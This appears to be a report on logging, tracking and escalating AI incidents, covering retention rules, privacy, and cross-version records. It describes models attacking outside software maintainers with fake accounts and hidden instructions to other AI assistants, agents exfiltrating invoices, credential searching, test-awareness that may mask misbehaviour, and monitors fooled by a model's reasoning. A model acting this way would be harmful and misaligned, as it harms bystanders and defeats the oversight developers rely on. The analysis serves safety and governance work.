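The note should also give the number of the log entry it came from. If a monitor flags a conversation, a reviewer opens a case about the flag, and a manager mentions the case in a weekly summary, the company has three entries about one observation. With the entry numbers, software can count the separate observations.

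Finally, someone should put the notes in date order on one page, because a person sorting AI alerts may have even less time to read than Surrey's staff had in Sara Sharif's case. For the invented invoice case, the page might look like this.

| Date | What happened | Source | Interpretation | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Agent saved a note to copy invoices to an outside address | Log entry 118 | None | None |
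| 9 June | Another agent sent 14 invoices there | Log entry 902 | Monitor: unusual recipient | Opened an alert |
| 10 June | Customer asked why the invoices had gone there | Customer's email, about entry 902 | Support worker: probably the customer's own setting | Closed the alert |

A reader in July can see that the customer's email and the alert concerned the same event, and that the support worker closed the alert on a guess. But a chronology made only from concerns would miss the March line, because nobody was worried in March. Someone would have to go back through the memory records to add it.

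Nobody has shown that notes like these improve decisions about AI. The nearest evidence is the American trial of risk scores in child welfare, which tested a single number rather than a chronology.

### The EU's six-month minimum

The EU AI Act requires "high-risk" AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These include systems for certain listed uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and safety components in products such as medical devices. A general chatbot is usually not considered high-risk.

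*Article 12* of the EU AI Act, which the European Commission publishes online, requires the logs to help people identify when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and to help them monitor it in use. The article prescribes specific contents only for remote biometric identification systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match, and who checked the result. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the Act does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation, so a company could comply and still be unable to explain the invoices.

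Providers, the companies that develop the systems, must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other laws, especially those on data protection, require otherwise (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*). The appliedAI Institute notes that deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must also keep logs for at least six months.

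None of this applies yet. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, according to Pustozerova and colleagues.

Keeping logs for six months may be enough for a sudden failure, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this period can end before anyone recognises an attack that builds up in small steps. For example, suppose the five independent signs of danger described earlier appear 60 days apart.

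| Company deletes its logs after | Most signs it ever holds at once | Probability of danger, from those signs |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 1 | 0.3% |
| Six months | 4 | 7.5% |
| A year | 5 | 20% |

Some of the real cases also took longer than six months. The shooting in Tumbler Ridge came about eight months after OpenAI's ban. Anthropic did not find the January break-in until August. AR was first referred to Prevent more than four and a half years before the murders in Southport.

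If someone notices each sign when it appears, the company can keep a dated note of each one and delete the conversations, and the signs can still be counted later. The full log is necessary only for signs that nobody noticed. That is a strong reason to keep it in some cases, because Anthropic could search for break-ins and later find a false tip only while the transcripts still existed.

### What the companies keep

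Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. The largest companies' published terms varied widely that year.

| Company, in 2025 | Ordinary conversations | Conversations kept longer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 days by default | Up to two years for policy breaches; up to five years if a consumer agreed to let the company train on them |
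| OpenAI | ChatGPT: until the user deleted them, then usually up to 30 days. Business access through its programming interface: usually up to 30 days | Where the law or security required it |
| Google (Gemini app) | 18 months, unless the user changed the setting | Up to three years for conversations that human reviewers had read |

Companies often revise these terms, so the figures show the range in 2025 and may not match a current contract. The retention periods also serve different purposes. A chat that stays in a user's account for years is kept for the user's convenience, and the company's safety staff may never look at it.

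OpenAI and Anthropic also offered some customers "zero data retention", under which the company stores no inputs or outputs unless the law requires it. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want that privacy. Ezell and colleagues accept that zero retention may prevent a full investigation, but suggest that strict rules on who qualifies could make misuse less common. That is plausible, but such rules do little about faults in the model, which may give a dangerous answer to a careful hospital as easily as to anyone else. The hospital can keep its own logs, though these may leave out the model's reasoning.

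Logs of a company's tests of its own models are an easier case because they contain little private information about users. The main reason to delete them is the cost of storage. Anthropic's slow discoveries are a reason to keep them well beyond six months.

### What users stand to lose

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts, affairs and thoughts of suicide, and about relatives and colleagues who never agreed to any company's terms. One question about a rash reveals little, but two years of questions linked to one name can amount to a medical, financial and family history. A social worker's file on a family may be just as intimate, but agencies open one only when they have a reason, whereas an AI company's logs cover everyone who uses the product.

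Once a company keeps logs, others can seek them in court. In November 2025 a US judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs to newspapers suing it over copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). The judge thought OpenAI had not explained how this put users' privacy at risk, given a protective order in the case. Still, the users had no part in the dispute. The court had earlier ordered OpenAI to keep chats that users had deleted, so a company can't guarantee that it will delete logs on schedule.

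People who expect someone to read their conversations may also stop asking for help. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) explains that OpenAI's policy from January 2026 allows it to disclose user data to prevent an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury. If a teenager with violent thoughts knows this and says nothing, the company gets no warning and the teenager misses a chance to be talked out of violence. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* reports that experts urged caution when the Canadian government threatened a new law after the shooting.

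The evidence for this effect comes from other settings. Jonathon Penney found in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell after news broke in June 2013 of mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency. Looking something up is different from confiding in a chatbot, and many people confide in chatbots even though the companies' terms allow staff to read some conversations. The effect is probably real, but its size is unknown, and it may be largest among the people a company most wants to help.

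### British Columbia's order to OpenAI

The Tumbler Ridge case has led to a dispute over who may see the shooter's logs. In February 2026 the province's Information and Privacy Commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and about the "specific interactions" between its products and the shooter, but the company did not comply. The commissioner's office opened an investigation in June and in September ordered OpenAI to produce the information. OpenAI then asked the Supreme Court of British Columbia to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). The commissioner's office announced the challenge on 27 October (Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC, *Newsroom*).

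The privacy regulator is investigating how OpenAI used personal information in ChatGPT's responses and whether that was appropriate, including whether the responses could have influenced the shooter's behaviour. It can't judge this without seeing what the model wrote, which means reading private conversations. The office had already worked with other Canadian regulators on a separate investigation, which concluded in May that OpenAI had broken privacy law when it first developed ChatGPT, according to the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026).

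The provincial government wanted the logs too. Its attorney general, Niki Sharma, said OpenAI had refused to share the chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). The province sued the company in California in September, as victims and their families had done.

OpenAI tried to keep the logs secret in those lawsuits. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 8 December, except for passages about weapons and explosives. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that OpenAI had cited British Columbia's privacy law, the Canadian police investigation and a US law against disclosing users' electronic communications. Corley replied that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, that nobody in British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest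 in more than a month, and that OpenAI had not shown that the US law applies to ChatGPT.

OpenAI had a fair point that publishing a person's conversations is a serious step, even after that person's death. But the logs record how ChatGPT responded, which is central to the lawsuits, so the company had its own reasons for wanting to keep them secret. A regulator who reads the logs in confidence exposes much less than a court that publishes them, so users' privacy is a weaker reason for refusing the regulator. OpenAI may have other grounds for refusing, such as a provincial office's limited powers over a California company.

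### Ways to reduce the cost to privacy

Redaction removes names and other identifying details. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting the logs in an incident report while the company keeps the full version for investigators. A company that redacted logs before storing them might delete the school name that made a threat urgent. Even in a report, the most private passage may be the one that matters. The plaintiffs in California wanted to redact possible sexual content involving a minor, but Corley refused because how ChatGPT allegedly responded to such prompts is part of the central issue.

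Pustozerova and colleagues suggest replacing the narrative in standardised reports with categories broad enough for many incidents to share. This also makes it harder for an attacker to provoke an incident to make a company reveal its secrets. But a report containing only "office agent, data leak" would not help another company work out why its own agent might obey a hidden instruction.

A company can also replace the user's name with a code and keep the key elsewhere. Staff can then see that the same unnamed person has caused concern four times. Sidhu and colleagues warn that research on re-identifying people casts doubt on how well this protects users, and conversations are especially hard to disguise. Someone who mentions a small town, a job and an illness may be the only person who fits that description. A code tied to an account also can't link a user's records if they open a new account,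 as the Tumbler Ridge shooter did. Tying the code to a phone number or device instead would catch more returning users, but it would also make the profile of each user more complete.

Anthropic's 2025 retention periods show a third approach, which is to delete most conversations quickly and keep the flagged ones. This can greatly reduce how much is kept. When Anthropic searched its transcripts, the program flagged about 2% of them. However, weak signs most need linking, and a monitor is least likely to flag them. Ezell and colleagues would therefore also keep logs longer wherever an agent does risky work, such as making purchases or financial decisions, whether or not anything has gone wrong. That would preserve more of the weak signs, but also more records of people who only used an agent to shop.

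Controlled access leaves the log intact and limits who can open it, for example to a few trained staff who must record their reason each time. Outside investigators could read it on the company's premises. This preserves the most evidence, but it relies on the people with access not to misuse it. In February 2026 British Columbia's privacy commissioner reported 71 snooping incidents by 36 healthcare workers after the Lapu Lapu Day attack on a Vancouver street festival. A record of who opened each file can reveal such snooping, but only afterwards, and a court can still order the company to hand over the log.

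The least intrusive method is to link records by what the model did and leave out who was using it. A developer could keep a list of every occasion on which a model submitted false information through a web form, with the model version, the tools and the settings, but no user identifier. This loses little information about faults in the model, since the same fault will turn up with many users. But the developer needs to know in advance what to look for, because once it has deleted the conversations, it can't go back and count a behaviour that nobody had thought of.

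This method can't find a dangerous person. OpenAI would have had to link records about a user to connect the shooter's second account with the first, and none of these safeguards removes that need. A company could limit such linking to accounts a human reviewer has judged dangerous, and delete the link on a fixed date. It could also tell the user about the record and allow an appeal, much as the Dutch index does, but a dangerous user would then learn that the company was looking for a second account.

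## Following an incident from one model version to the next

Linking records by what a model did is difficult because the model keeps changing. When a new version is released, staff may mark an old fault as fixed because they have retrained the model, or leave it filed under the name of a version that nobody uses any more. Either way, someone who searches for the new version's name will not find the earlier record.

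Social workers who showed "start again syndrome" set a family's history aside in a similar way, often for kind or practical reasons. AI developers also have practical reasons for setting old cases aside. Anthropic closely studied three of its models' break-ins but not the fourth, from January 2026. It had found that break-in much later, and it involved an early version of an older model, trained on a different mix of tasks. METR was to examine all four. A company with limited staff should probably concentrate on the models people are using now, but if a new model has the same fault as an old one, the old case is evidence about both.

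The comparison with families is only an analogy. A new model version may share most of its training with the previous version, or much less, so the developer has to test whether an old fault has carried over.

### What the record should contain

In one incident, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 could break into a simulated computer network and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic says that AISI had deliberately left internet access on and that the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In the worst run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker reaches a target by corrupting software that the target may install. It tried to plant malicious code in a public software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. It created several fake accounts to press the maintainer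 to accept the code, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions.

According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July 2026. AISI (2026) later wrote that the attack had caused no real-world harm.

For a record of this behaviour to stay useful after Mythos 5 has gone, it would need to hold:

- An identifier for the behaviour. AISI's number for the incident, INC-2026-07-28-01, covers actions by both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, so it identifies an event. "Attacks outsiders to complete a security task" needs its own number and a written definition, so that staff can add later events to it.
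- The versions in which people saw the behaviour, and those they tested without seeing it, with the number of runs. A version is more than the model. Ezell and colleagues point out that faults can also come from the system prompt or the scaffolding, the code that passes information between the model and its tools.
- The conditions. Here, these were a hard task, an open internet connection and no safeguards.
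- The remedy, and where it sits. In September 2024 Anthropic changed how Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions about recent news by adding an instruction to its system prompt. Such a remedy is lost if the next version gets a new prompt, and it may never reach customers who use the model through its programming interface, where there may be no system prompt.
- The test that showed the remedy worked, with the figures.
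- The grounds for reopening the record, such as one confirmed case in ordinary use, or the removal of the instruction that had solved the problem.

The test result matters because a remedy may work only partly. In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026) added one line to the task: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." In the ten scenarios that had provoked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra most often, runs with an attack on outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. That is a large improvement, but a record marked "fixed" would not show that 8% of runs still included an attack.

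Computer security already has a similar system, described by Pustozerova and colleagues, in which a known flaw can receive a Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) identifier that helps people track the flaw and its remedy. EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, is CVE-2025-32711. The system suits ordinary software better than models, because a patch can remove faulty code, whereas retraining may only make a behaviour rarer. Pustozerova and colleagues also leave open how to tell whether an incident with one agent applies to others. The six-part record is therefore a proposal, and nobody has shown that it would prevent repeat incidents.

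### How public databases treat repeats

Public databases mostly record events. The AI Incident Database gives each incident one entry and attaches the news reports about it. In 2022 it introduced "variants", incidents with the same causes, harms and AI system as one already listed. Editors file these under the earlier entry. This keeps repeats together, but someone still has to decide whether a new model version is the same system. The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor groups news articles that seem to concern the same event, so if a successor model showed the same fault a year later, the monitor would probably list it as a new event.

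The databases also have no agreed way to count repeats, and the method chosen can change the total considerably. Anthropic reported four break-in incidents, but they took place over seven runs because Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the same target in four of them. Readers comparing model versions need both the number of incidents and the number of runs.

Incidents are also hard to classify. The AI Incident Database hosts several schemes for sorting them by cause or harm, but nobody has applied any of these schemes to every entry. Sidhu and colleagues note that old categories stop being informative as technology changes, while new ones make it hard to compare recent incidents with earlier ones. A scheme based on methods that predate the transformer, the design behind today's language models, would put most current incidents under "other".

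These databases can alert a developer to a fault in someone else's model, but they don't record how often people used each version without trouble, so they can't be used to tell whether the fault is becoming more common. The model's own developer has that information or can get it.

### Adding up events across versions

A record that spans versions can reveal a pattern that looks like luck in any single version. Suppose that, by chance, a developer expects to see one false web-form submission during the life of each version, and that staff see three. If the events are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. The probability of three or more when the average is one is

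1 − e⁻¹(1 + 1 + ½) ≈ 0.080, or 8%.

A reviewer could reasonably let this pass, because if the developer tracked 200 such behaviours, about 16 would reach three events by chance in any given version. But suppose the next three versions also have three events each.

| Versions added together | Events expected | Events seen | Probability of at least that many by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 8% |
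| 2 | 2 | 6 | 1.7% |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4 | 12 | 0.09% |

Four reviewers who each see one version would each see a result that chance produces 8% of the time, and they might all dismiss it. Someone with the combined record would see a total that chance produces about once in 1,100 times. Three events in one version are only 3.7 times as likely if the true rate is three per version as they are if it is one, but twelve events over four versions are 178 times as likely. The probability of a real fault also depends on the base rate.

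### Changed usage, changed detection and late grouping

The calculation assumes that people used each version equally. If use doubled with every release, the developer should expect one event in the first version, then two, four and eight, for a total of 15, so 12 would be slightly fewer than expected. The developer can correct for this by counting events per million tasks, separately for each kind of task, since a version that people use mainly for browsing has more chances to submit a form than one they use for writing.

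It also assumes that the developer's monitors are equally good at finding the events for each version. Perhaps staff expected one event per version only because the old monitor caught a third of them. A new monitor that catches them all would find three, even if the model had not changed. Public databases have this problem too, because their totals depend partly on how hard volunteers look. The AI Incident Database keeps a leaderboard to encourage people to submit reports.

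A decline in detection is more dangerous, because it can make a fault seem to disappear. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 break-in. The model had reasoned that its surroundings were simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that nobody was being harmed. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. A developer that still has logs from old versions can run the same monitor over every version's logs and recount the incidents. This makes the comparison fairer, though a model whose reasoning misleads the monitor will still look better than it is.

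The third problem arises when staff see the events before deciding which ones belong together. Anthropic now regards some earlier behaviour as milder forms of what went wrong in the break-ins. Claude Fable 5 had justified price-fixing in a business test after calling the practice unethical, and Claude Mythos Preview had used low-level access to a computer's processes to search for users' credentials. Grouping these with the break-ins makes sense, but nobody would have chosen this group without knowing about the break-ins.

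Large logs contain so many odd events that someone looking for a pattern can usually find a dozen that look alike. If staff could group the events in 500 independent ways, and each group would contain four events on average, there would be a 37% chance that at least one group contained 12 or more by chance. Old cases are therefore best used to define a type of incident. The developer can then test that definition on later events, sorted by someone who doesn't know which version produced them.

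### The replay on newer models

Rerunning one scenario on several versions avoids some of these problems, because testers can choose how many times to run each version and can examine every run. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) did this at AISI after the July incident, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Another program simulated the internet, so the models could not reach real people.

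On a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its work and continues from that summary. The researchers took the summary from the original incident, just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and added up to 16 facts or corrections indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all of them added, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, although when asked separately it said that this would harm a real person. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack.

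A second experiment used 100 similar invented scenarios. In each, earlier attempts at a security task had failed and the model could reach people who were not part of the task.

| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Main reason in its reasoning when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
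| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

The behaviour almost vanished in Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 but grew with each OpenAI model tested, so a newer version is not always safer. The two scores of 0% also mean different things. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical obstacles, which a more capable successor might overcome. Recording only "not seen in GPT-5.5" would have been falsely reassuring about GPT-5.6 Sol. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, since it ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of its 200 runs.

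### Why remarks about being tested matter

Järviniemi and colleagues decline to say how much of the fall from 60% to 0.3% between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 comes from better alignment, meaning how far a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, while Anthropic's later models did so far more often. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't.

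Suppose, as an extreme case, that both models attack in about 61% of the runs in which they don't suspect a test, and never attack when they do. Mythos 5 would then need to suspect a test in only 2% of runs to have its attack rate of 60%. With no other improvement, Mythos 5.1 would need to suspect one in more than 99% of runs to reach its rate of 0.3%. It is therefore likely, but not certain, that something else improved too, because a model may suspect a test without writing it down.

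GPT-6 Astra's 32% rate may be too high, whereas the low rates of the newer Claude models may be too low. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated, and a model may attack more freely if it thinks nobody real is involved. But Mythos 5 had also called its target simulated when it attacked a real person in July. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model says its surroundings are simulated.

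Anthropic ran its own replication, based on the Mythos 5 break-in, and got a much worse result. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 misbehaved about 30% of the time, though only after stating that their environment was simulated. The two teams used different scenarios and counted different acts, so the figures need not conflict. But a developer might close the record if it kept only AISI's figure for Mythos 5.1, and would leave it open if it kept only Anthropic's.

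XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) presents the two organisations as disagreeing about whether training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Anthropic has some evidence for training. Adding more exercises in good conduct reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate, although Anthropic found no single root cause. For now, the record should include both sets of results and stay open.

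### Getting the record to the person who decides

Presfield High School had AR's full file on its own system, and nobody opened it. Similarly, an AI developer could keep an excellent record of the Mythos 5 attack, and nobody might open it a year later, when different staff are preparing a release with a different name.

A developer can turn the record of an incident into a test that runs automatically on every new version, so that nobody has to remember the incident. Anthropic has added one such test to its pre-release checks, a faulty security exercise with no permitted solution. The results should appear beside those of earlier versions, because a 5% failure rate is an improvement if the previous version failed 60% of the time but a decline if it never failed. Since models increasingly recognise tests, the developer also needs to keep writing new variants, or a good score may show only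 that the model recognises the exercise.

People who sort alerts need the record while the alert is on their screen. A search for similar words would often miss it. For example, a note about price-fixing and a note about a malicious software package share almost no words, so linking them depends on someone having given both the same behaviour identifier. The screen should show only one or two close matches, with the reason for each, because alerts about things people already knew piled up quickly in the Dutch index.

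An old record can also mislead reviewers. Someone who has just read about the Mythos 5 attack may mistake a harmless request to a software project for another attack, much as later case conferences tended to endorse the first assessment of a family. Where time allows, reviewers could write down their own view of the new event before they open the old record, then note whether the record changed that view.

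Those notes would let the developer measure whether retrieval works. The developer could also give past alerts to two groups of reviewers and show the earlier records to only one group. If that group read the records but made no better decisions than the other, the problem would be in the records themselves or in how people weighed them, and a better search tool would not help.

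## Escalation: who must act, and on what

A reviewer can read the old record, judge the new alert correctly and still lack the power to act. Escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it. Governments have begun to require AI companies to report their worst incidents to an official body, but they mostly let the companies decide how smaller concerns reach someone who can act.

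### What companies must report by law

Three American states have passed laws about "frontier" models, those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
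- Harm results from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The model must have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
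- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same list with shorter deadlines. The Illinois governor signed the state's act in July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

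The EU sets a lower bar, since one death or one case of serious harm to health is enough to require a report. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, providers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. They can follow a Code of Practice that sets out how, though they may also comply in other ways, according to ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A reasonable suspicion that a model caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure is also enough to require a report, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025).

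| Rules | Deadline for the first report | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days after discovering the incident | Already in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours after determining that an incident has occurred, or learning enough to reasonably believe it | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois law | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred | 1 January 2027 |
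| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | August 2026 on paper |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Rules since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |

Pustozerova and colleagues say Article 73 applies from August 2026, but companies may report little under it before December 2027 because the EU has postponed its main requirements for high-risk systems.

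If a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states also require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. In New York, the developer must still send the 72-hour report, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

### What falls below the threshold

As written, the state laws would probably not have required a report on the GPT-4o update, the false tip to the Philadelphia police or the Tumbler Ridge account. The first two caused no known death or injury of the kind the laws describe. Eight people died in Tumbler Ridge, but OpenAI had not lost control of its model, and an ordinary shooting is not one of the listed catastrophic risks. The 24-hour rule would not have helped in June 2025 either, because it applies only once there is a critical safety incident, and a user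 who may be planning violence is not one.

The thresholds can also miss a series of small harms. Suppose an unsupervised agent takes $600 by false pretences from each of two million customers. The total is $1.2 billion, but the California law counts damage from "a single incident". The thefts exceed the threshold if they count as one incident, but each falls far below it if they are counted separately. Nobody has settled how to count a repeated failure, and a company that discovers the thefts one complaint at a time will naturally treat them as separate incidents.

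The EU's lower threshold has a similar gap. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) lists early detection of risks among the aims of Article 73, yet the duty to report starts only when serious harm has happened. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission considers the signs that lead up to a serious incident "often dispersed, ephemeral, and easily lost", and wants providers to track them beforehand. That would help an investigator afterwards, but it does not oblige anyone to act on the signs.

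### Wider reports, and reports in stages

Some researchers want companies to report every incident and near miss. The reason, as Sidhu and colleagues explain, is that harms that look insignificant individually can be severe in total. Such reporting would burden companies and the authority, especially if people have to read each report. An office that received thousands of reports about trivial errors could easily overlook an important one.

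A company could instead count its minor events by type and send the authority the totals, with details of any type that is becoming more common. This would take less work than reporting each event, though the authority would have to trust the company's categories. A regular channel already exists, because the three states ask large developers for quarterly summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

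Sidhu and colleagues also propose reporting in stages. The company would send a first report with what it can reasonably know, then follow-ups and a final report. The authority would link the reports with a shared identifier. The company would mark details such as dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. The EU's Code of Practice already works similarly, with updates every four weeks until the company resolves the incident and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). California merely allows a developer to amend its first report.

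Reporting in stages makes a 72-hour deadline workable, since few companies will understand a complicated failure in three days. It also reduces the danger that an early guess becomes the official explanation, as first assessments of families often did. In the template from Sidhu and colleagues, the reporter describes what the system did without explaining why, and enters suspected causes in a separate field. But the identifier links only reports about the same incident. If a similar incident happens the next month, it gets a new identifier, and somebody still has to notice the resemblance.

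### Six rules for inside a company

Most concerns will never reach an authority, so the company's own rules matter more. The child-death inquiries suggest six.

Each concern needs one named owner. In Southport, many people knew of concerns about the danger to others, but those concerns had no "destination". New York will require large developers to name three contacts, but the contacts' job under the law is to answer officials' questions. An owner must assess the risk and be able to act on it, for example by switching off a feature. Sidhu and colleagues surveyed the published safety policies of 11 developers and found that Anthropic's names an officer accountable for certain interim safety measures. Only four of the 11 explicitly described a way for staff to escalate concerns or blow the whistle, though the others may have procedures they don't publish.

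A handover should count only when the recipient accepts it. Police in Lancashire thought they had done their part once they had sent a referral, and one English council never picked up a case that another had transferred electronically. Until someone accepts a concern, the sender should still own it. The recipient could accept by writing a sentence describing the danger, which might have exposed the missing details in Darryn Clarke's case. A busy team may refuse everything, so if nobody has accepted a concern after a day, a manager over both teams should have to assign it.

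People who raise a concern should be told what came of it, because those who get no answer may stop raising concerns. California requires large developers to give a monthly update to an employee who uses the company's anonymous channel, and Illinois will too. But these duties cover only staff whose work concerns critical safety incidents, and only when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. A support worker who passes on an odd complaint has no right to an update. Telling that worker "we closed this because it was a test account" takes a minute, and the worker may know that the account belonged to a real customer.

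Staff also need a way to appeal decisions they disagree with. Some OpenAI employees wanted to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge account, and managers decided against it. Someone outside the employees' own line of management should be able to review such a decision, within hours if a person may be in danger. California requires large developers to share anonymous disclosures with their directors every quarter, which would be much too late. Allowing one appeal per concern, with a written answer, would prevent endless argument. An appeal would not guarantee a better decision, since the reviewer might apply the same threshold.

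The fifth rule is that when several small concerns involve the same behaviour or user, somebody should review them together, however low each one's rating. Only separate observations should count, and they should trigger only a review, because the evidence may still be too weak for anything more. A company with good data could use a sequential test instead of a simple count.

Whoever closes a concern should write down why, and what would reopen it. Prevent's officer closed AR's first referral partly because she believed other agencies were already supporting him. If closing a concern for that reason had required confirmation from those agencies, she would have had to ask who was assessing the danger to other pupils.

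### A thousand false alarms a day

These rules could overwhelm the people who have to follow them. Suppose a company has a million sessions a day and ten of them are of real concern. Its monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest.

| | Real concern | No real concern | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | 1,000 | 1,009 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 998,990 | 998,991 |
| Total | 10 | 999,990 | 1,000,000 |

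This monitor is excellent. It is 900 times as likely to flag a session of real concern as any other session, whereas the equivalent ratio for Browne and Saqi's screening of families was about 7. But fewer than 1% of its flags are correct, because only one session in 100,000 is of real concern.

At five minutes a flag, the queue takes 84 hours to read, or a day's work for 12 people. If the company employs four, they will read about a third of the flags that day and, if they choose at random, find about three of the nine real cases. They will also close about 111 harmless flags for each real one, so they will get used to closing flags. Sidhu and colleagues call this alert fatigue, and expect sensitivity and workload to become harder to balance as systems grow.

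The company could make the monitor flag fewer sessions. If it wrongly flagged 0.02% of sessions and caught six real cases, reviewers would have about 200 false alarms to read, but four people a day would get past the monitor instead of one. A second, slower program that checks the monitor's flags might do better. If it kept eight of the nine real cases and cleared 95% of the false ones, reviewers would have 58 flags to read, which would take less than five hours. This depends on the two programs making different mistakes, because adding the second doesn't help if both misclassify a real threat as fiction.

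Sidhu and colleagues recommend that companies set limits for false alarms and missed cases, record both, and adjust the monitor after every major change to the system. False alarms are easy to count from the queue, but missed cases are much harder to count, because a reviewer who checked 1,000 unflagged sessions at random would have only a 0.1% chance of finding the one the monitor missed. The company would have to plant realistic cases and see how many the monitor caught, and planted cases may be easier to catch than real ones.

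Giving each of 1,009 flags an owner, an accepted handover and a written explanation would also be absurd. The six rules make sense for the few concerns that remain after a first reading. A reviewer could close the rest by choosing a reason from a short list, so that the company can still count them.

### Grouping the flags, and what that can hide

Many flags are about the same thing. If software sorted the 1,009 flags into 40 groups by behaviour and a reviewer read up to five from each, the reviewer would read at most 200 flags, which would take about 17 hours instead of 84.

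Grouping works well for faults in a model. Suppose six of the nine real flags concern an agent that invents answers on web forms, and all six are in a group of 20 flags. A reviewer who opens five flags from that group at random has an 87% chance of seeing at least one of the six. The reviewer can then open the rest and see six examples of the same fault. If reviewers took flags in order of arrival instead, each might see only a single oddity.

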